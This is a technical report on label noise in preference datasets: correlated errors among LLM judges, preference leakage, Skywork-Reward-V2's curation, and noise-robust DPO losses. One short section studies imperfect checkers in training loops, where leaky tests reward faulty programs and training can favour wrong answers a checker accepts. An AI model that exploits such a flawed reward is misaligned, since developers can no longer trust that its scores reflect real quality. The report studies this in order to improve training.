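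A preference pair has only one wrong verdict, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. The important question is how often they are wrong on the same pair. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs from RewardBench, a test set with trusted labels for evaluating judges and reward models. They built ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

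Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 68% of the time.

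Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result with nine models from seven families. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to two independent ones. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made no difference. On another task, asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

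The same pattern appears in tasks other than judging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them.

These results don't make panels useless. A panel often does a little better than its average member, and a developer needs reference labels to find out which member is best. They do undermine a popular kind of filter that keeps only pairs on which the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. (The questions included many on which people disagree, so the figure for ordinary preference pairs may be lower.)

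Hossain and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only the pairs on which at least three quarters of ten judges agree. They applied it to 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs after reversing the reference labels on 20% of them. When the reversals depended on simple style features such as length, the judges' majority was wrong on 9.9% of the kept pairs. When the reversals fell on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the wrong response, the majority was wrong on 20.9%. In the second case, the measured correlation between the judges' votes went down, so the judges appeared more independent even though their majority was wrong more often.

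Mixing different kinds of judge helps more than adding similar ones. The errors of frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges alone still did better, at 93.3%, because the open judges were much less accurate.

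### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour text derived from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as the inflated score a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model.

To measure leakage, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. For each judge in a pair, they calculated the percentage by which the win rate it gave its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The leakage score is the mean of the two judges' percentages. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the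 score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Two judges can score zero because they have the same preferences, so a score of zero doesn't mean that they are unbiased.

Leakage weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
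|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not reveal the problem. Style seems to account for much of the effect, since rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later test with GPT and Gemini.

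Most of these students learned by imitating whole answers. Li and colleagues also tested a setup closer to a preference pipeline, in which the large models only chose between two responses and the student learned from those choices through DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, which suggests that leakage through labels alone is much weaker than leakage through text.

The experiments concern evaluating finished models, not filtering pairs, but the same bias would affect the constructed pipeline. If the judge is related to the large model that wrote every chosen response, it is biased toward confirming the label regardless of quality, so it will keep more of the mislabeled pairs. The risk is smaller where one model wrote both responses, because both then have the style familiar to the judge. A developer who evaluates the trained model with the same judge is also unlikely to notice the damage.

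### When noisy labels train the next judge

Some pipelines run in a loop. In the standard design, described in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model answers a set of prompts, scores its own answers, turns the scores into preference pairs and trains on them with DPO. The resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

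Whether noise grows in such a loop depends on how training affects wrong labels. If each new judge copied the old labels and added independent errors at a rate of 2%, the product formula would apply in every round. Noise would rise from 14.7% to 21.2% after five rounds and 26.5% after ten, and would approach 50% with further rounds.

A judge trained on labels with random flips can be more accurate than those labels, though it will still learn any systematic errors in them.

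The transition matrix covers both effects. If each round makes a fraction a of the correct labels wrong and corrects a fraction b of the wrong ones, the noise rate moves toward a / (a + b), regardless of where it started. With a = 2% and b = 20%, that level is 9.1%. Five rounds would therefore lower the unfiltered pipeline's noise rate from 14.7% to 10.7% but raise the filtered pipeline's from 5.4% to 8.0%.

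Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the corresponding rule for reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and an imperfect checker rewards the ones it accepts. Let p be the share of wrong answers and J the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²,

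where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, drift if it is zero and take over if it is negative. Noise in the checker slows learning down but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J stays positive. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python programs and added errors to the checker on purpose, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as the formula predicts.

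J is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for the constructed judge and 0.10 for the judge that shares earlier mistakes. Both would reduce the share of wrong answers if used as checkers in such a loop, but starting from 14.7%, the second would reduce it only about a fifth as fast.

Experiments with naturally imperfect checkers partly agree with the formula. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions to integration problems, with about 10% errors in each direction, and kept improving. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with tests that let some faulty programs through. The share of faulty programs among those rewarded fell in one model family and stayed flat in two others, even with twice as much training.

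Part of the reason may be that J averages over all kinds of wrong answer. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones may still accept 95% of one kind of wrong answer. Training would then favour that kind over right answers, even though J is well above zero. The leaked rewards in the programming experiment were in fact concentrated on certain tasks.

A biased judge also limits the gains from more rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied loops in which a model generates data, a verifier discards data that looks wrong, and the model retrains on the rest. They proved for linear regression that such a loop can improve the model at first but eventually converges to the estimate built into the verifier. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter verifier changes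 how quickly the model converges but not the estimate it converges to.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this, because it proves that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the reward in the proof is the probability that the model itself assigns to a response, so the process improves the model's consistency with itself. A model that confidently prefers long answers to correct ones could become more confident in that preference through the same process.

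## Skywork-Reward-V2 and its published agreement rates

The constructed pipeline used invented error rates, but Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, has published measurements from a real one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million and trained a series of small reward models on those. It also reports how often people agreed with the labels that different parts of the pipeline produced.

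The dataset, SynPref-40M, combines pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model wrote the prompt, the responses or both. The pairs already had labels, which the pipeline kept, replaced or reversed. The paper divides this work into Stage 1 and Stage 2, each of which includes several stages in the narrower sense this report has used so far.

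### Stage 1: people and guided language models

Stage 1 covers about a million pairs. Language models first describe each pair with five attributes: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging the pair. Annotators then judge some of the pairs using this information, a search engine and AI assistants. They must look up factual claims and have an assistant run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Skywork calls the annotators' labels "gold" and the language models' labels "silver".

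The work runs in eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. Skywork trains a reward model on the silver labels and tests it on the gold ones.
2. A search program looks for unverified pairs that resemble the gold pairs on which the reward model was wrong or unsure. If the reward model gives the gold label a probability p of 0.5 or less, the program retrieves eight similar pairs. Above 0.5 it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 brings in four pairs and p = 0.95 brings in one.
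3. A group of language models labels the retrieved pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. The developers combine repeated verdicts from each model, then combine the results across models.

Over about nine months, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, well below the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for a human comparison.

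Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on, so the gold pairs are not a random sample of the 40 million. An error rate measured on the gold pairs may therefore underestimate the rate in the rest.

### Stage 2: keeping, relabelling and flipping

Stage 2 processes the remaining pairs without people, using two reward models. The "best" model is the strongest one from Stage 1 and was trained on silver labels. The "gold" model was trained only on pairs that people had verified.

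One rule keeps a pair's label if the best model scores the chosen response higher. Otherwise, the language models judge the pair again, with gold examples in the prompt. A second rule keeps a pair only if the gold model agrees with the original label and either the best model or the language models agree too. About 5 million pairs passed the second rule without new labelling.

The whole pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Skywork then tried to recover the discarded pairs by swapping "chosen" and "rejected". It trained seven of its eight reward models on the 26 million kept pairs alone, and an experimental eighth on those plus flipped pairs. Flipping adds a new label error whenever the filter has discarded a correctly labeled pair.

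### Agreement on attributes and labels

Skywork had annotators check the attributes a language model assigned to a random sample of 500 items. They accepted the task type in 96.2% of cases, the level of controversy in 90.6% and the objectivity tag in 87.4%, with margins of error of two to three points. They rated the lists of desired qualities 4.52 out of 5 and the guidelines 4.03. The acceptance rates may be somewhat too high, since the annotators saw the model's answer and only had to accept or reject it.

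None of these figures is a stage error rate, because a wrong attribute doesn't reverse a pair by itself, though it can contribute to a reversal later. For example, if a matter of taste is tagged "objective", a judge may look for a factual difference and choose the response the user would like less.

For the labels themselves, Liu and colleagues had different methods label the gold pairs again and counted how often each method matched the original human label:

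| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Full method, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

About 75% of the pairs in SynPref-40M are objective. With that mix, language models alone would disagree with the gold labels on 28% of pairs, people without tools on 20% and the full method on 9%.

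The full method's lead over unaided people depends partly on the gold labels used as the reference. Annotators made these labels with AI tools, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 served as both annotators' assistants and judges. If a model's mistake led an annotator to the wrong label and the model repeated that mistake as a judge, the shared error would count as agreement. The gold set also supplied both the test pairs and the examples in the judges' prompts. A retrieved example with nearly the same prompt and responses as a test pair could reveal the answer, and the paper doesn't describe a separate test set that would rule this out.

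Mistakes in the gold labels that the judges did not share would instead make the method look worse than it is. But the gold set also leaves out pairs that people could not decide, so 9% is probably too low for silver labels in general.

### From agreement rates to a noise rate

The Stage 2 test is closer to an audit of the finished data. Skywork drew random pairs from the kept and flipped portions and asked people to judge them. The table gives the share of kept pairs in which people agreed with the original label and the share of flipped pairs in which they agreed with the reversed label. Skywork repeated the test with two of its older reward models in place of the new ones.

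| Reward models used as the filter | Kept pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

If every human disagreement marks a wrong label, the full filter leaves a noise rate of 14% among kept pairs and 8% among flipped ones. For a dataset of 26 million kept and 14 million flipped pairs,

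e = (26 × 0.14 + 14 × 0.08) / 40 = 11.9%.

A dataset of 60,000 pairs with the same mix would have 7,140 wrong labels, with 5,460 among the 39,000 kept pairs and 1,680 among the 21,000 flipped pairs.

The paper doesn't state this noise rate, and the calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The 86% applies to all kept pairs. Some of them entered through Stage 1 or through a verdict from the language models, and those may have a different error rate. The Stage 1 pairs matter little: if all one million were right, e would fall by only 0.35 percentage points.
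- All 14 million discarded pairs return with their labels flipped. The paper doesn't give the number that Skywork actually used. With only half of them, e would be 12.7%.
- People's judgements are correct, and one response in each pair is really better. Where the two are equally good, a disagreement is not an error.
- The rates in the samples match the rates in the whole groups.

The same figures imply that the original labels were poor. People disagreed with 14% of the original labels among the kept pairs and 92% among the flipped ones. Across all 40 million pairs, that is 16.5 million wrong labels, or 41%, slightly above the 20–40% that Gao and colleagues call usual. In the filter formula's terms, the two reward models kept 95% of the correctly labeled pairs and 22% of the mislabeled ones. They filtered better than the judge in the constructed pipeline, which kept 90% and 30%, but they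 started with much noisier data.

The older 8-billion-parameter model agrees with some of the original labels in the pool and disagrees with the rest. People rejected 31% of the labels it agrees with and 57% of the others, so the rejection rate for the whole pool must lie between those two figures. Apart from sampling error, at least 31% of the original labels therefore conflicted with human judgement, and this lower limit doesn't depend on the 26-to-14 split.

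### Two older models with one teacher

Combining the two older reward models did not measurably improve agreement over using the larger one alone. Agreement was 71% on kept pairs and 60% on flipped pairs for the combination, compared with 72% and 61% for the larger model.

Combining the two models should have helped if their errors had been independent. If 58.7% of the original labels were right, as the calculation above implies, the odds of a right label are 58.7 to 41.3, or 1.42. Support from the smaller model raises the odds to 69 to 31, a factor of 1.57, and support from the larger one raises them to 72 to 28, a factor of 1.81. With independent errors, the two factors would multiply, so a label that both models supported would have odds of 1.42 × 1.57 × 1.81 = 4.0 and would be right about 80% of the time.

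The paper doesn't explain how Skywork combined the two models. The 80% figure holds if the filter kept only pairs that both models supported. Averaging their scores would probably have helped less. Even so, the result was slightly below the better model's, which suggests that the two often made the same mistakes.

Their training data probably explains this. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained both models on the same 82,000 or so pairs, and a single reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled 73% of them. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became "chosen" and "rejected". The researchers suspected a bias because ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger models. They lowered the small model's scores by a fixed amount before selecting pairs, but this could not change the order within a pair,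 because the same model had written both responses. Any bias in ArmoRM's ordering would therefore have reached both reward models.

The new models also share some errors. By the same calculation, labels that both the best and the gold model support would be right about 93% of the time if the models' errors were independent, but Skywork measured 86%. Some overlap is expected because the gold model was trained on human labels, and the best model was trained using language models that were given examples of those labels.

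The reward models that researchers used to check UltraFeedback are similarly linked. ArmoRM extends FsfairX, and both learned from Preference 700K, which Skywork also used in Stage 1. Since FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, Skywork's newer models have probably seen some UltraFeedback pairs too, although *Helpful or Safe?* treated one of those models as trained without that dataset. All three models agreed with roughly three quarters of UltraFeedback's labels, but they aren't three independent checks.

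### The missing sample size

Liu and colleagues say the pairs behind the filter table were randomly sampled but don't say how many there were. They say budget limits kept them from examining the discarded pairs rigorously, so the sample may have been small. The next table shows the 95% interval around 86% for three possible sample sizes, using a standard formula for proportions.

| Kept pairs checked | Interval for agreement | Noise rate | Wrong labels in 60,000 kept pairs |
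|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.9–91.5% | 8.5–22.1% | 5,100–13,300 |
| 500 | 82.7–88.8% | 11.2–17.3% | 6,700–10,400 |
| 1,000 | 83.7–88.0% | 12.0–16.3% | 7,200–9,800 |

With 100 checks in each group, the estimated noise rate for the mix of kept and flipped pairs would be 11.9%, plus or minus about five percentage points. With 1,000 checks in each group, the margin would be about 1.5 points.

The sample size also affects which comparisons in the filter table are reliable. The gap between the larger old model and the full filter, 72% against 86%, is unlikely to be chance even with 100 pairs for each. The gain from adding the best model to the gold model, from 84% to 86%, could easily be chance with 500. The one-point drop from the larger old model to the old pair could also be chance, so the lack of a clear gain is better evidence of shared errors than the drop itself.

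At Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, a larger check of 1,000 labels would have cost only $100 to $700, and the annotators could have finished it in half a week. Outsiders could do the same check only if they had the data. Readers asked on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) whether Skywork would release SynPref-40M, and the page showed no reply as of May 2026.

### What human guidance added

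Skywork also measured how curation affected the trained reward models. It used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs and averaged each model's scores over six benchmarks, most of which test whether a model chooses the better response. The table compares the scores at the start of the process with those at the end of the eighth round.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
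|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Automatic filtering | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Automatic filtering and flipping | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering and flipping with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data did not make up for poor labels. When Skywork added 12 million uncurated pairs in Stage 2, the reward model did no better than the initial one. In a separate experiment, a model trained on almost all the popular public preference datasets scored 68.9 across seven benchmarks, while a model trained on the best single dataset scored 69.4. With curated data, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, to outperform the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

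Automatic filtering levelled off at 74–75, compared with 83 for the full method. Human guidance raised the score for filtering alone from 74.2 to 79.0, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest comes from flipping, which added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. Automatic flipping lowered the score in six of the eight rounds. The agreement rates may explain this difference. If 92% of flips are right, the flipped pairs have fewer label errors than the kept ones, but at the two older models' rate of 60%, four in ten of the added labels are wrong.

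The gain from flipping is better evidence than the gain from filtering that many original labels were reversed. Filtering can help by removing ties and unclear prompts, even if few of the removed labels are wrong. Flipping returns the removed pairs with their preference order switched, which should improve a reward model only if the new order is right more often than not.

A smaller set of experiments, limited to the first round, measured the parts of the human contribution separately. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which may be random variation between training runs. Adding similar gold examples to the models' prompts raised it by another 0.9 points. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model.

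The gain in score depended heavily on what the annotators were given. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw the attributes, and by 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and models trained on these sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point rise is not clear evidence of a benefit. An auditor who asks reviewers for a quick reading of two responses may therefore get reference labels that are little better than the labels being audited.

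A small number of human labels can improve a dataset a lot if the pairs are well chosen. Skywork's annotators verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at most about 2% of the final 26 million. *RLTHF* describes a method that uses a reward model's scores to find pairs that language models probably mislabelled, and sends those to people. On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, it matched the results of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human work.

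## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Skywork's results link better labels to better reward models, but nobody knows the exact noise rate of its data. To measure how label noise affects performance, researchers flip a chosen share of a dataset's labels and train a model on the result. Repeating this at several flip rates gives a curve of performance against noise. Users can then set a tolerance from this curve, which is the highest label noise rate they will accept.

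### The first noise curves

Gao and colleagues ran the most controlled of the 2024 experiments. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering as a helpful assistant (part of HH-RLHF). An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined which response was better, so by that standard a dataset without flips had no noise. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They then trained the same language model on these pairs with DPO, at noise rates of up to 50%, and measured how often the reward model preferred the language model's new answers to those it gave before DPO.

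Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped somewhat at 45% noise and became harmful only when the labels were completely random.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) flipped labels in Anthropic's HH data, which has about 170,000 dialogues, and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the result. The model ranked new pairs in the same order as the dataset's labels 63.6% of the time with no added flips, 61.3% with 20% of labels flipped and 55.2% with 40%. Guessing gives 50%, so flipping 40% of the labels removed 62% of the model's advantage over chance. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 54.4% of the time with no added flips and 49.0% with 40%.

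Reward models seemed more robust to flipped labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model that had been right 70% of the time would be right only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

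The same experiments help explain why accuracy holds up. As Shen and colleagues added flips, the models' probabilities moved toward 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a loss of confidence alone doesn't lower it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, and shrinking them all has the same effect as strengthening the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Some loss of confidence can improve calibration, though. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

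### What noise costs in pairs

Flipping a fraction e of labels at random multiplies the signal in the data by 1 − 2e. This factor is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, which also shrinks as stage errors combine. Pairs also differ in topic, wording and other ways unrelated to quality, and the scatter from these differences shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. To keep the same ratio of signal to scatter as without flips, a developer therefore needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

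Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived this factor formally in *Provably Robust DPO*. They proved that the error of a model trained with a noise-corrected loss is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of trained parameters. The result applies to a simplified model, in effect one that trains only its last layer, and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. Because it is an upper limit on the error, fewer pairs may be needed in practice. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived the same factor with a different method. In their analysis, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)² when good and bad responses are hard to tell apart.

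| Noise rate | Signal left | Noisy pairs needed per clean pair | Clean pairs that 60,000 noisy ones are worth | Equivalent halvings of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.23 | 48,600 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.78 | 21,600 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 | 2,400 | 4.6 |

The last column accounts for the shape of the noise curves. Raising the noise from 0% to 10% is equivalent to about two thirds of a halving of the training data, while raising it from 35% to 45% is equivalent to more than three halvings. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the training data improved accuracy by 2.4–4.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that gained most from extra data. At 30% noise the formula gives 2.6 halvings, which implies a loss of 6–12%, compared with a measured loss of 6–15%.

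The same arithmetic shows whether a filter removes enough noise to justify the pairs it discards. In the constructed four-stage pipeline, 60,000 unfiltered pairs with 14.7% noise are worth about 29,900 clean ones. The judge that keeps 30% of wrong pairs leaves 48,700 pairs with 5.4% noise, worth about 38,700 clean ones. The judge that shares the earlier stages' mistakes leaves 53,100 pairs with 13.3% noise, worth about 28,600 clean ones, so the developer would do slightly better without that judge.

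### Flips added to existing noise

Most of these experiments started from data that already contained wrong labels. Flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset where 20% are already wrong leaves 32% wrong, by the rule for combining stage errors (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32). Wu and colleagues warn that their results at "0% flipped" do not describe clean data, as do Wang and colleagues.

If 25% of HH's labels were wrong to begin with, the results for Pythia-2.8B look like this:

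| Flips added | Total noise | Accuracy | Advantage over chance, relative to no added flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 63.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 62.3% | 90% |
| 20% | 35% | 61.3% | 83% |
| 30% | 40% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 40% | 45% | 55.2% | 38% |

The curve then covers only noise rates from 25% to 45%, so it gives no direct evidence about the lower rates that most audits aim for. The test labels come from the same dataset and are probably just as noisy. If a quarter of them are wrong, and those errors are independent of the model's mistakes, accuracy against correct labels fell from about 77% to 60%, roughly twice the published drop.

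The 25% figure comes from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), which introduces Hölder-DPO, a training method that needs no verified labels. In ordinary DPO, badly misranked pairs have the most influence. Hölder-DPO multiplies the weight DPO gives each pair by the model's own probability for the label, raised to a power γ, so the influence of those pairs fades to zero. It then estimates the noise rate from how well the trained model's probabilities fit the data, and flags that share of the pairs, starting with the least probable labels.

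Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate on data with known label flips. On film reviews, it was accurate up to 20% noise and then levelled off. At 40% noise, the default γ of 2 gave an estimate of 24%, and a γ of 6 gave 41%. A user with real data would not know which setting to trust. The estimates were almost perfect on a version of HH in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor responses, because the wider gap in quality within each pair makes flips easier to spot.

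The original HH data has many close pairs, so the estimate of 25% could be too low, as it was for film reviews, or too high if it counts ties as errors. In many of the flagged pairs, both responses answered a prompt that a model should refuse, and such pairs may have no correct order. Removing the flagged pairs still improved every training method the researchers tried. Plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

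### Losses that allow for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can also leave the data alone and correct the training loss. The robust DPO (rDPO) loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues does this. If L is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and L′ is the loss for the same pair with its label reversed, then

L_rDPO = ((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e).

Let A be the DPO loss under the right label and B the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − e the dataset has the right label, and the formula gives ((1 − e)A − eB) / (1 − 2e). With probability e it has the wrong label, and the formula gives ((1 − e)B − eA) / (1 − 2e). If we average these two results, weighted by their probabilities, the B terms cancel and the A terms add up to A. On average, the developer is therefore training on the clean loss without knowing which labels are wrong.

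The rDPO loss corrects for flipped labels only on average across pairs. At a noise rate of e, it adds e / (1 − 2e) to the weight of every update, including updates from reversed pairs. This addition is 0.33 at 20% noise and 2 at 40%, while the weight in ordinary DPO never exceeds 1. Reversed pairs move the model further in the wrong direction than they would in ordinary DPO, and the model improves only because correctly labeled pairs outnumber them. As a result, rDPO removes the bias but still needs many more pairs at high noise rates.

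The rDPO correction worked very well in one test. GPT-2-large, a small older model, learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. The average was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.88 with DPO on the flipped labels and 0.99 with rDPO on the same labels. The test was favourable, though, because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had removed near-ties beforehand.

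In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared rDPO with newer methods, tuning the settings of each. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on data with 0%, 20% and 40% added label flips. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model.

| Method | HH: 0 / 20 / 40% | TL;DR: 0 / 20 / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
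| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

Dr. DPO is the method of Wu and colleagues. In its default setting it weights each pair in proportion to the probability that the model gives to its label, so it doesn't need a flip rate. UDPO is the new loss of Wang and colleagues:

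L_UDPO = −log((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)), with a = e / (1 − e),

where Δ is the chosen response's lead in score. Apart from a constant, this is −log((1 − e)σ(Δ) + eσ(−Δ)), which measures how probable the observed label is once the chance of a flip is included. As with Hölder-DPO, badly misranked pairs lose their influence.

UDPO has a practical advantage for someone with audit results. Setting e too high provably does no harm in the ideal case, whereas rDPO with the wrong rate can do worse than plain DPO. An audit usually gives an upper limit on the noise rate, and a developer could use that limit as e in the loss. The proof assumes that people always agree on the better response. Where they disagree, setting e too high would treat their disagreement as noise and make the model overconfident.

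IPO, an alternative to DPO that uses a squared loss, does not correct for label noise. Yet on TL;DR without added flips, it improved on DPO by as much as the noise-corrected losses did. Much of DPO's shortfall there may therefore come from overfitting, so the corrected losses' gains there are weak evidence about how noisy TL;DR is.

The rankings also differ across studies. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B on the same two tasks and used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's answers with those of plain DPO. IPO lost to DPO at every flip rate, while rDPO and Dr. DPO won more comparisons than they lost. Qu, Li and Yuan's own method, which beat DPO by the largest margin in every setting, learns a weight for each pair by checking whether the model still prefers the same response after the prompt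 is translated into Chinese and back.

On HH, however, the learned weights hardly separated right from wrong labels at high noise. With 20% added flips, Qu and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.54 for unflipped pairs and 0.39 for flipped ones. With 40% added flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. If HH starts with 25% noise, adding 40% flips brings the total to 45%, which leaves little signal for a method to learn which labels to trust.

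### Cleaning the data first

The largest comparison of cleaning methods is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li (2025) present in *Clean First, Align Later*. They applied 13 methods to four datasets, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for two ways of finding suspect pairs.

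| Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs where GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs where most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs worked better than reversing them on all four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the six reward models had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or vague questions, and some correct labels. Reversing these pairs wouldn't fix the prompts and could make correct labels wrong. Skywork got good results from reversed pairs only with reward models trained on human-guided labels.

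GPT-4o alone did worse mainly on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality. If both responses were harmful, it still had to pick one, so it kept the pair about half the time. The six reward models tended to disagree on such pairs, which made removal more likely.

Removing pairs can also lower performance where the labels are mostly right. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest or most negative score gaps lowered the average score at every rate tested, from 4.11 for the full dataset to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed. On HH, the same method did best with 30% removed. This is consistent with a lower noise rate in UltraFeedback but doesn't prove it, because the benchmark has no verified labels. It measures the benefit of cleaning but can't show how many of the removed labels were wrong.

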